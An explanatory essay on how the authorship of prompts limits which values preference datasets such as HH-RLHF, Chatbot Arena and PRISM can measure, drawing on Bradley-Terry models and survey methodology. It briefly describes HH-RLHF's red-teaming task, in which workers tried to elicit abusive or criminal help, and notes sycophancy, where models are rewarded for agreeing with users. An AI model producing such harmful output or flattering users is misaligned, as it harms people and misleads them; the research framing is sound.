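# How user-written prompts shape which values preference datasets can reveal

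## What a preference dataset records and who writes its prompts

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a record of which one a person preferred. The prompts are questions or requests like those people type into a chatbot, and the responses usually come from language models, which generate a chatbot's text. Companies use these datasets to train their models to give answers people like, and other groups use them to rank models. Many of the choices depend on a response's frankness, caution, tone or respect for a belief, so researchers also treat the datasets as evidence about human values.

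In many preference datasets, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt. People who write prompts therefore help decide which conflicts between values the dataset covers. If nobody asks whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, the dataset can't record whether people prefer the frank answer or the kind one. Some researchers think people should still write their own prompts, since outsiders cannot know in advance what matters to them. Others object that free choice leaves many values unmeasured. It can also be argued that the responses on offer matter more than the prompts, or that researchers should design the prompts to cover chosen values. The dispute rests partly on the hypothesis that people who choose freely write too many novel, provocative or humorous dilemmas and too few mundane ones.

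### From a choice to a score

Suppose someone writes a prompt saying that a friend wants an honest opinion of her first novel, and that the novel is bad. Response A advises gently telling her so, while Response B advises only praising the good chapters. The person picks A, and the dataset records the prompt, both responses and a mark beside A. The prompt describes an everyday dilemma, a minor conflict of values from ordinary life. The choice is a value trade-off because A serves honesty better and B serves kindness better. The mark shows only that the person preferred A to B. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that training method, points out that the chosen answer need only beat the alternatives shown, and that every response in a comparison may be wrong.

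Developers pool thousands of such marks with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score, and the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores. In symbols, with $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the scores:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

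Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%.

To build a reward model, developers train a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They adjust the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then tune the chatbot so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A leaderboard uses the same formula but scores whole language models instead of individual responses, then ranks the models by score. The two uses are similar enough that scores from one can be converted to the other. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 points on the Elo scale, the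 rating system used in chess.

The plain formula has no room for a draw. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use an extension that has. Writing $\eta$ for A's advantage over B and $\nu$ for a general readiness to call a tie, they set

$$\Pr(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

so that ties are likeliest when the two sides are level. The tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the person names no winner, can then serve as a measurement in its own right. Other collectors discard it. Bai and colleagues offered their workers a scale of preference strength, dropped every comparison at the weakest setting, and treated the rest as equal wins.

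A leaderboard score is a single number, so readers can't tell which questions produced it. Two sites could compare the same models with similar judges and rank them differently because their visitors ask about different things.

### The prompt as the first of three factors

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process that generates a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

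$$\Pr(\text{prompt}) \times \Pr(\text{responses} \mid \text{prompt}) \times \Pr(\text{choice} \mid \text{prompt, responses})$$

Someone supplies a prompt, one or more language models answer it, and a judge chooses among the responses. The vertical bar means "given", so the responses depend on the prompt, and the choice depends on both the prompt and the responses. The dispute about who should write prompts concerns the first factor, which describes the prompts.

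Movva and colleagues use the factorisation to distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature on which the candidate responses differ, so the data could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response people chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the first two factors, so researchers can list them before anyone votes.

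The prompt also affects the other two factors, the responses and the judge. Responses to a request for a bread recipe have little room to differ on loyalty or forgiveness, however varied the models that write them. When the prompt's author also judges the responses, the choices recorded under prompts about abortion come only from people who decided to bring up abortion. Their preferences may differ from those of people who would never raise the subject with a machine.

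Practitioners have not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Lambert, who credits the question to the researcher John Schulman, gives sycophancy as the reason to separate the two jobs, since prompt writers may reward a response for agreeing with the view they put in the prompt. But a conversation of several turns needs its writer present to reply, so barring writers from judging mostly rules out collecting long conversations.

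### Who writes the prompts

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows who wrote the prompts. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families from five companies and found that they describe the judging fairly openly but give few details of how prompts are selected. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early exception. Its prompts came mainly from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test page, and about 40 contractors ranked the responses. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models don't include these details. According to Lambert, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

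The evidence therefore has to come from open corpora, and seven of them recur. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created HH-RLHF. OpenAssistant, described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), drew on more than 13,500 volunteers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. HUMAINE is a project by Petrova and colleagues. Community Alignment, presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), had 3,603 annotators in five countries. The remaining two came from public websites. Stanford Human Preferences came from the discussion site Reddit, and Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, came from a page where anyone can ask two models a question and vote.

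| Dataset | Who writes the prompts | Instruction to the author | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid US crowdworkers | Helpfulness part: ask for help, advice or a task. Harmful-request part: try to make the model respond harmfully | The author |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers; a lottery picks which prompts go forward | Explore a diverse and challenging range of inputs | Volunteers who take ranking as a separate task |
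| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users, posting for other readers | None from researchers | Other Reddit users, through their votes |
| Chatbot Arena (now Arena) | Visitors to the site | No assigned topic | The author |
| PRISM | Paid participants | Three invitations: anything at all, something tied to the author's values, something controversial | The author |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK | Choose a topic and keep going for at least three turns | The author |
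| Community Alignment | Researchers, for 1,146 preset prompts; annotators, for the rest | For annotators' own prompts, PRISM's invitation to discuss something tied to their values | The annotator, with at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts |

In the strict sense, a prompt is user-written if the person who judges the responses also chose its topic and wording. OpenAssistant and the Reddit data mostly or entirely fall outside this definition because one person writes the prompt and others judge the responses. They are still useful for comparison because their prompt writers address other people, and people also wrote most of the candidate responses.

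The instructions also show that "free choice" is a loose phrase. A visitor to Arena and a worker on HH-RLHF's harmful-request task both write their own prompts, but the worker is told to make harmful requests. Even when the instructions are open, researchers may filter the prompts they receive. Writing prompts was so popular among OpenAssistant's volunteers that Kilcher and colleagues had to ration it, using a lottery to select prompts. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were only an opening prompt that had not yet been selected. Several other volunteers reviewed each selected prompt and could have it removed as spam or as unsuitable. The first factor therefore depends on the author, the instructions and any later selection.

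### HH-RLHF: an open invitation in 2022

HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless") predates ChatGPT. Its creators had little experience with chatbots, and their models were weak by today's standards, but researchers still define later datasets by how they differ from it.

Bai and colleagues asked workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to talk with 52-billion-parameter language models. They accepted only US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "master" qualification, and later hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two responses, chose one, and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers offered some guidance, such as a warning that lying isn't helpful, but mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

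Workers did two tasks, each in a separate version of the interface. In the helpfulness task, they asked for anything that text could provide, such as an answer, an edit, or advice on a plan, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmful-request task, called red-teaming, they tried to get the model to use abusive language or help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response. The conversation then continued from that response. Conversations tended to improve as they went on in the helpfulness task and get worse in the harmful-request task.

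The data arrived in three batches:

| Batch | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmful-request comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Models whose best responses an early reward model had picked out | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models retrained roughly every week | 22,000 | 0 |

Harmful requests make up about 27% of the total. That share reflects which task the researchers assigned and when they stopped assigning it, so it does not measure how often the workers would have written such requests unprompted.

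The HH-RLHF workforce was small, and its members contributed unequally. A demographic survey drew responses from 115 general workers and 28 "select" workers, but Zhang and colleagues give only the first number as the dataset's annotator count. Select workers regularly received the high-priority tasks, while general workers mostly did red-teaming on a looser schedule. At an early stage, some 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues reviewed these people's work and chose the select workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, on the theory that people who write interesting conversations also judge well. They generally discouraged repetition, and they conceded that this may have pushed experienced workers towards more esoteric exchanges. Their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time.

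The invitation became less open as the project went on. In a message to the select workers, the researchers suggested having the model summarise a pasted article in exactly two bullet points, asking it whether it has a family, or asking it a nonsense question, such as why one should add machine screws when cooking pasta. Workers who followed these suggestions still wrote their own prompts, but some of the topics now came from Anthropic.

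A reward model trained mainly on one of the two parts did much worse than chance on the other. The preferences it learned from requests for help led it to favor the wrong responses to requests for harm, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed this. The result shows that a reward model's scores can be badly wrong on a different population of prompts, but it cannot isolate the effect of the prompts, because the judges also answered a different question in each part.

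### Why a value has to differ before anyone can measure it

Return to the friend with the bad novel, and suppose a researcher wants to know how much weight people give to honesty. For each pair of responses she records a number $z$: 1 if A is the more honest, −1 if B is, and 0 if they are equally honest. A logistic choice model then puts the chance of choosing A at

$$\Pr(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

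where $\beta$ is the weight on honesty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta z$ in place of the gap in scores. Movva and colleagues fit an equation of the same form, with an added constant and a correction for the length of the responses.

If the two responses in every pair are equally honest, $z$ is always 0, so $\beta z$ is 0 for any $\beta$. The model predicts a 50% chance whether the weight $\beta$ is 0, 5 or −5. All these weights fit the data equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

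The same reasoning gives the precision of the estimate when some pairs do differ. In a logistic model each pair contributes information equal to $z^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing A, and the standard error of $\beta$ (the typical size of its sampling error) is one divided by the square root of the total. Suppose the true weight is near zero. Then $p$ is about one half, each pair that differs contributes a quarter, and each pair that does not contributes nothing. With $n$ differing pairs the standard error is

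$$\text{SE}(\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n/4}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Two datasets of 1,000 pairs could cost the same to collect but differ greatly in how precisely they let a researcher estimate the weight on honesty. If 10 of the pairs differ by one unit on honesty, the standard error of that weight is about 0.63. If 500 do, it is about 0.09. With 10 such pairs, the 95% margin is 1.24 either way, so an estimated weight of zero is compatible with the honest response winning anywhere from 22% to 78% of the time. With 500, the range is 46% to 54%.

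A larger dataset can compensate when few response pairs differ on a value such as honesty. It takes roughly 100 pairs that differ in honesty to distinguish a 60% win rate for honest responses from an even split. If only one pair in a hundred differs this way, the dataset needs about 10,000 comparisons. Real data usually need more, because this estimate assumes that the choices are independent and that nothing else separates the responses. Choices are not independent when 20 people supply most of the data, and if honest responses also run longer, the researcher has to work out how much of the preference is for length.

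A value can thus be absent from a dataset or present but rare, and these problems need different remedies. Absence can arise at either of the first two factors. There may be no prompt that raises the value, or the responses to a prompt that raises it may not differ on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss and receives only secular consolation, so nobody can record a preference for religious consolation. In both cases the value's weight is undefined, and estimating it requires a different kind of comparison. If the value is only rare, the estimate is noisy, and more of the same data will make it more precise.

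A dataset can also cover too few settings, which is harder to spot because the standard error looks fine. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 pairs differ on honesty, but all of them concern a starship captain deciding whether to lie to the crew. The estimated weight has a standard error of 0.09, but it applies only to honesty in that setting. The dataset contains no pairs that differ on honesty toward a friend who has written a bad novel. To apply the estimate there, the researcher must assume that the weight is the same in both settings, and no comparison in the dataset can test that assumption. Coverage therefore has to mean both how often and in how many settings a dataset contains comparisons that bear on a value.

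HH-RLHF has a version of this problem. Its 44,000 harmful-request comparisons should show very precisely how its workers ranked responses to someone trying to trick a machine into wrongdoing. Ordinary requests that merely look bad are a different setting, and the researchers evidently wanted more of them. They suggested that the select workers ask for help with sensitive-seeming tasks, such as turning an angry email full of curse words into a friendly one, so that the researchers could distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely.

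## The case for letting people write their own prompts

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues let Chatbot Arena's users write their own prompts because they wanted varied data and thought that the freedom to ask anything would attract visitors (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Kirk and colleagues let PRISM's participants choose their own topics so that people could express in their own words what is important to them and why. Beyond giving three broad invitations, they tried to influence the choice as little as possible.

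### Use, importance and framing

Developers want a chatbot to do well on the questions people will actually ask, and the obvious way to get those questions is to collect them from users. Chiang and colleagues contrast their site with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that rarely allow open-ended answers and can leak into models' training data. If the prompts are a fair sample of use, they also include each kind of question about as often as people ask it, without anyone planning the proportions. For example, a conflict between honesty and kindness that arises in one conversation in fifty will appear in about one prompt in fifty.

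People also know which issues matter to them, which researchers may not. A researcher listing moral conflicts would probably include abortion and euthanasia but might never think of a couple whose parents expect to name the baby. PRISM contains a small sign that researchers' lists are incomplete. Its opening survey asked 1,500 participants to rate the importance of several qualities in an AI model, such as factuality and creativity, and 332 of them also wrote something in a box marked "Other".

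Whoever writes a fixed list of prompts also decides what is at stake in each one. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from a 2005 survey, in which 51% of Americans favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favored letting doctors assist such patients "in committing suicide". A researcher who writes a prompt on assisted dying also has to choose a wording, and everyone who judges the responses then sees the issue described that way. People who write their own prompts can describe the problem as they see it.

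The argument from use and the argument from importance don't always favor the same prompts. A woman might ask a chatbot for recipes all week while what matters most to her is how to care for her father. A sample of her ordinary use would contain the recipes, but she would be more likely to bring up her father if she were invited, as in PRISM, to raise something tied to her values. Defenders of user-written prompts often make both arguments, but a single dataset may not satisfy both.

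### What a fixed list does to people's answers

Survey researchers have long had a similar dispute about whether people should answer in their own words (open questions) or choose from a list (closed questions). Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes how two divisions of the US Bureau of Intelligence disagreed about which to use in the 1940s. Paul Lazarsfeld, who mediated, concluded that both produced data of about the same quality, so open questions weren't worth their extra cost. Closed questions gradually became the dominant form in surveys.

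Later experiments showed how much a list of options affects people's answers. After the 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked Americans which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some people heard five options and could volunteer another, while others heard none. Pew Research Center reports that 58% of the people given the list chose the economy, compared with 35% of those without it. Only 8% of the first group gave an answer outside the five options, compared with 43% of the second. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) cites a larger difference in an experiment on what people value in a job. Nearly everyone who saw the researchers' five answers picked one of them, but nearly 60% of the people who answered freely said something else.

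These experiments support the claim that a researcher's list hides what people would have said, but they also show people failing to mention things they readily endorse. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on the list, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% mentioned it when there was no list. *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003) describes a similar result from a 1986 study by Schuman and Scott, in which many people picked the invention of the computer from a list of important social changes, though few named it unprompted. Schaeffer and Presser think the options can change how people understand the question. A person asked about social change may think of wars and laws, and not realize that inventions count until she sees one on a list.

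When people choose an answer from a list, the list may have given them the idea or reminded them of one they already had. Krosnick leans towards open questions. He reports that research did not support critics' fear that people would answer with whatever was most salient instead of what was most apt, and that several early studies found open questions more reliable and more valid than closed ones. In an experiment described in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) found that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Schaeffer and Presser are more cautious. They say that for some choices of format, including a checklist against an open question, research shows that results differ but not which format is best, or even what "best" means.

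The wording of an open question also affects the answers. ScienceBlog reports a Stanford University and Associated Press poll that asked two open questions. Asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 54% of people named an economic issue and 2% an environmental one. Asked what would be the most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody acted, 16% named the economy and unemployment, and 21% named global warming and the environment. The wording of PRISM's invitations, or HUMAINE's request to choose a topic and keep going, could similarly affect what people write about.

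The survey evidence also fits some preference datasets better than others. Respondents to each of these questions said directly what they thought important. PRISM's values invitation is similar, so the comparison is fairly close. Arena visitors get no such question, and a visitor's request for a limerick doesn't show that limericks matter more to her than her other concerns.

### Letting respondents add to the list

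Salganik and Levy devised the pairwise wiki survey, which lets respondents add to the list of answers they are judging. The organisers pose one question and supply some starting answers, called seed ideas. Respondents see two ideas at a time on a website and pick the better one or click "I can't decide". They can continue for as long as they like and type in an idea of their own at any point. If the organisers approve it, it joins the pool of ideas that later respondents compare.

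Ideas that arrive late would normally collect few votes, so the site shows neglected pairs more often. It also displays a running score. An idea with $w$ wins and $l$ losses scores

$$100 \times \frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

so a new idea starts at 50, and an idea with 30 wins and 10 losses has about 74. For their published results Salganik and Levy fitted a fuller model, which estimates how much each respondent values each idea. There the score is the chance that an idea would beat a randomly chosen rival for a randomly chosen respondent. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.95.

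They tried the method with the New York City Mayor's Office, which wanted ideas for a greener city, and with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which asked what action was most needed in education.

| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses to pairs | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Seed ideas | 25 | 60 (6 later withdrawn) |
| Ideas submitted by respondents | 464 | 534 |
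| Submitted ideas that organisers approved | 244 | 231 |
| Respondents' share of the final pool | 91% | 81% |
| Respondents' ideas among the ten highest-scoring | 8 | 7 |

Respondents' ideas took most of the top ten places in both surveys, but they made up a slightly larger share of the pool. In New York, 2 of the 25 seed ideas reached the top ten (8%), compared with 8 of the 244 from respondents (3%). Respondents' ideas also scored lower on average, so typical members of the public were not better at writing ideas than the officials were.

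Salganik and Levy say respondents' ideas took the top places because there were many of them and their scores varied widely. Suppose, for illustration, that scores in each group follow a bell curve. The 25 seed ideas average 55 with a standard deviation of 10, while the 244 ideas from respondents average only 50 with a standard deviation of 15. About 12 of the respondents' ideas should then score above 75, and probably none of the seeds. If the respondents' ideas varied no more than the seeds, only one or two would pass 75. An open invitation brings in many weak ideas and a few excellent ones, and the voting separates them.

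Interviews with the organisers suggest that the winning ideas added new proposals and more specific wording. One New York respondent proposed plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they needn't idle in port. The idea wasn't among the city's seed ideas, and an official thought that staff might have overlooked it because it fell between the energy and freight teams. Other respondents reworded familiar aims. The top idea in New York was to keep the city's drinking water clean by banning fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, in its watershed. The Mayor's Office would have written "protect the watershed". The respondent's wording comes closer to a real trade-off because it makes clear who would object and what would be given up.

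Most preference datasets use only half of this procedure. People contribute prompts, but other people don't vote on whether those prompts raise anything important, and usually only the prompt's author judges the responses. An eccentric prompt therefore has the same weight in the data as an important one. Community Alignment comes closer because several people judged the responses to many of its prompts, but nobody voted on the prompts.

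Wiki surveys don't remove the organisers' influence either. The two organisers rejected about half of the submitted ideas as inappropriate or duplicates. The respondents also weren't a random sample of any population, and a few of them contributed much of the input. If New York had allowed only one idea per person, it would have lost nearly half of its submissions, though officials had uploaded some of these in bulk from public meetings.

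### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used a related method, which they called Collective Constitutional AI, to write rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online polling tool, to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The organisers turned statements with broad support into a constitution, or list of principles, and trained a model on it. They estimated that about half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written itself.

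That leaves a good deal that Anthropic's staff had not put on their own list, as defenders of open submission would predict. But Polis asks people whether they agree with one statement at a time. A participant can agree that an AI should be honest and also that it should be kind, without revealing which she would give up if the two conflicted. To avoid this problem, Salganik and Levy made people pick one of two ideas. A vote for a principle is also weaker evidence than a choice between two responses, because the voter doesn't see what would be lost by following the principle in a particular case.

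### What Arena's founders claimed and conceded

Chatbot Arena is the largest early test of letting people write their own prompts. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users in more than 100 languages, though 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues wrote that these prompts accurately reflected real-world applications and covered a wide range of uses.

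To support the claim about variety, they converted each prompt into numbers representing its meaning, grouped prompts with similar numbers, and had GPT-4 Turbo label the groups. This produced 600 topics, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts. That is good evidence that people don't all ask the same thing, but weaker evidence about values, because the method sorts prompts by subject. Ten groups of programming questions count as ten topics even if none of them involves a moral conflict. The method also needed at least 32 similar prompts to form a group, so it would overlook rare subjects.

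The founders also checked that the prompts could be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones. They drew 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. This test is sensible for a leaderboard, but it could mislead a researcher interested in values, since two equally capable models might give quite different advice about a friend's bad novel.

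Chiang and colleagues conceded that most of their users were probably hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. They also conceded that prompts typed into their chat page might not match how people use models in finished products or specialist fields, and that they had studied helpfulness but overlooked safety. These concessions are in tension with their claim to reflect real-world use. Later studies have classified the prompts to measure what Arena's visitors ask.

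### Whether a crowd covers a population's values

Even if every prompt matters to its author, the pooled prompts may not cover what matters to the population. Suppose 1,000 people each write one prompt about what they care about most, and all of them rank honesty between friends fifth. None of the prompts would be about honesty between friends. PRISM asked each participant for two conversations about values, which would still leave out everyone's fifth priority. In a wiki survey, one person could add honesty between friends and the other 999 could vote for it.

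The natural reply is that real crowds are large and varied, so somebody will raise almost anything. If each prompt has a probability $p$ of touching on a given value, and people write independently, the chance that $n$ prompts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a value comes up in one prompt in 10,000, a collection of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time. A collection of 240,000, the size of Arena's in early 2024, would almost certainly include it, in about 24 prompts. So the reply is right about whether rare values appear at all.

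Twenty-four comparisons are too few to estimate the value's weight precisely, though. Even if the responses differed on that value every time, an estimated weight of zero would be compatible with the favored response winning anywhere from 31% to 69% of the time. Collecting the roughly 100 comparisons needed to detect a 60% win rate would take about a million prompts.

The calculation also assumes that $p$ is above zero for the people who turn up, and that they don't all stay silent for the same reason. Arena's visitors must agree to let the site publish their data, so many of them might keep a family quarrel or a religious doubt to themselves. Another 100,000 visitors under the same terms would probably add more prompts without adding the missing subjects. Recruiting different people can help. PRISM tried this by drawing participants from many countries, and Kirk and colleagues found participants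 from varied backgrounds in every topic they identified. But varied backgrounds help only if they lead people to ask about different things. A worldwide sample will still leave out family quarrels if people in every country think a chatbot is the wrong place to discuss them.

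## The case that free choice of prompt leaves values unmeasured

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants from many countries, but they did not similarly sample the situations those people face. PRISM, Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE cover whatever participants thought to write about.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik made a similar complaint about his own field in the 1940s. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), he accused psychologists of a "double standard" because they scrutinised how they chose their subjects but applied their results to conditions they had never sampled. By his reasoning, a study needs a fair sample of situations to describe how people act in them, just as it needs a fair sample of people to describe people. Critics of free choice can apply the same reasoning to prompts.

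### What a test has to cover

Test designers start by defining a domain, the range of knowledge, skills or attitudes the test is meant to measure, and then sample items from it. A teacher might pick 20 words at random from the 500 on the year's spelling list. A child who spells 16 of them correctly can probably spell about 400 of the 500. The inference works because the teacher picked the words without regard to what the child knows. If the child had picked the 20 words, the score would be little evidence of how well the child can spell the other 480.

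*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can fail to measure its construct, the quality it is meant to measure. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also reflect something else, as when poor readers do badly on a science test because the questions are hard to read. One example comes from American standards for teaching mathematics, which define "mathematical power" to include knowing mathematics and being able to communicate it. A test of calculation alone would underrepresent mathematical power, even if it measured calculation well.

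Messick treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores, not of the test. The critics' objection therefore depends on what someone claims a dataset shows. Ten thousand comparisons about abortion and machine consciousness could be excellent evidence of how people want a chatbot to discuss those subjects, but they would underrepresent honesty if a researcher used them to estimate how much people value it in general.

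Nobody has a list of all the conflicts between values that people meet, the way the spelling teacher has a list of 500 words. Brunswik proposed sampling from the situations people meet in their lives.

### Sampling situations as they occur

In a representative design, researchers draw situations at random from the environment they want to describe, or construct situations that preserve its features. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how Brunswik sampled situations at random in 1944 to study how well people judge size. For four weeks, an experimenter accompanied a student through her daily routine. At 180 random moments, the experimenter asked her to stop and estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, then measured it.

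The student in Brunswik's study judged whichever object she was attending to, but she did not choose when to do so. If she had reported only the objects she found worth mentioning, the data might have contained more church towers and fewer teacups. People who write their own prompts can be selective in this way. A study of values that followed Brunswik's method would interrupt people at random moments and ask about the last conflict they had faced, however dull.

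Research on overconfidence shows that the choice of questions can matter a lot. Experimenters asked people questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore had more people, and how sure they were of their answers. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time. Many psychologists attributed this to a flaw in human reasoning, but in 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting suggested that the experimenters had picked too many trick questions.

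Suppose someone knows only that big cities tend to have busy airports. Among the 50 largest American cities, this rule picks the larger of two cities about 60% of the time. If experience has taught her how reliable the rule is, she will say she is 60% sure, and on random pairs she will be right 60% of the time. Atlanta had the busier airport but Baltimore had more people, so an experimenter who favors pairs like that one will make her look overconfident. The three researchers compared a selected set of questions with randomly drawn pairs of German cities:

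| Questions | Answers correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| Randomly drawn | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |

Hoffrage also co-wrote the account by Dhami and colleagues, but other teams got the same result. In a later review of 130 data sets, overconfidence was pronounced on selected questions and close to zero on representative ones, even after accounting for difficulty.

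The evidence is less consistent for studies that more closely resemble preference datasets. In these studies, researchers show an expert many cases and infer from the decisions how much weight each feature carries, much as an analyst infers the weight on honesty from choices between responses. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared weights inferred from realistic cases with weights inferred from artificial ones, and six reported a difference. In one, seven livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 features when they judged pigs described on paper, but fewer than 3 when they judged photographs. However, they saw only eight photographs, too few to reveal the influence of many features. In another study, business students put different weights on two features of a car depending on which set of cases they saw, yet both sets of weights predicted their ratings of further cars equally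 well. Dhami and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

Representative design also requires researchers to say which population of situations they want to represent, and Brunswik conceded that his own study of size had not defined one precisely. A critic of user-written prompts has the same problem, because the population could be all the conflicts people meet in a week or only those on which they might want a chatbot's advice.

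### How many situations one value needs

A value such as honesty is a category, and each prompt that raises it is one instance. Stimulus sampling means using several instances of a category in a study, so that researchers don't mistake the quirks of one instance for properties of the category. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, illustrate the need for it with research on whether jurors believe children. Some experiments found that jurors trusted child witnesses less than adult witnesses, some found no difference, and some found that jurors trusted children more. Most of these experiments had filmed only one child and one adult reading the same testimony.

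Wells and two colleagues then filmed 42 witnesses (14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults) and had seven people rate each one's credibility. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier experiments had compared one particular child with one particular adult, so adding jurors would only have made each misleading result look more certain.

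The same problem can be put in numbers for preference data. Suppose the honest response's win rate varies from situation to situation with a standard deviation of $\tau$. A dataset has $k$ situations with $m$ judgments on each, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single judgment within a situation. If the situations are a random sample, the standard error of the average win rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{km}}$$

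More judgments shrink only the second term. If $\tau$ is 20 percentage points and the average win rate is about 50%, a thousand judgments spread over 4 situations give a standard error of about 10 points. A hundred times as many judgments on the same 4 situations would leave it at about 10, but spreading the original thousand over 100 situations would reduce it to about 2.5.

This argument also counts against short lists of designed prompts. Thousands of people writing freely will probably describe more situations than a research team would, so critics need to show that the situations people write about mostly fall into a few kinds. Materials chosen by researchers have misled psychologists before. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* describes the research on "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals.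 Nearly all of that research used a single set of materials, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

Researchers easily overlook how narrowly a category was sampled when they see only its name. Wells and Windschitl sent psychologists a description of an invented study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. The strangers helped the man more often, and the stated conclusion was that people withhold directions from women. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members objected that the study needed more men and women when the description used the labels "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", but 63% did when it used the names Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. An estimated weight labelled "honesty" could likewise hide that most of the comparisons behind it concern one kind of lie.

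Wells and Windschitl don't require random samples of situations, which are often impossible to draw, and they offer no rule for how many situations are enough. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks psychologists have been choosing their materials for the wrong reason and should choose them to check that an effect has the cause they propose. Five to ten well-chosen cases can be plenty for this, and he wants the result reported for each one. In one study he reanalysed, people found it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if it was intentional. The average across 20 pairs of stories supported this, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables, and people may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

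His advice to look at each case works well for preference data, but his small numbers work less well, because a claim about how much a population values honesty has to hold for situations outside the dataset.

### Recorded votes in the European Parliament

Political scientists have studied a similar selection problem in legislatures. They measure party loyalty using roll calls, which are votes where each member's choice is recorded. In many parliaments most votes are not roll calls, and a party that wants one must request it. Parties may do so to keep their own members in line or to advertise a position. Roll calls therefore overrepresent votes that parties wanted recorded, just as user-written prompts overrepresent subjects that users wanted to raise.

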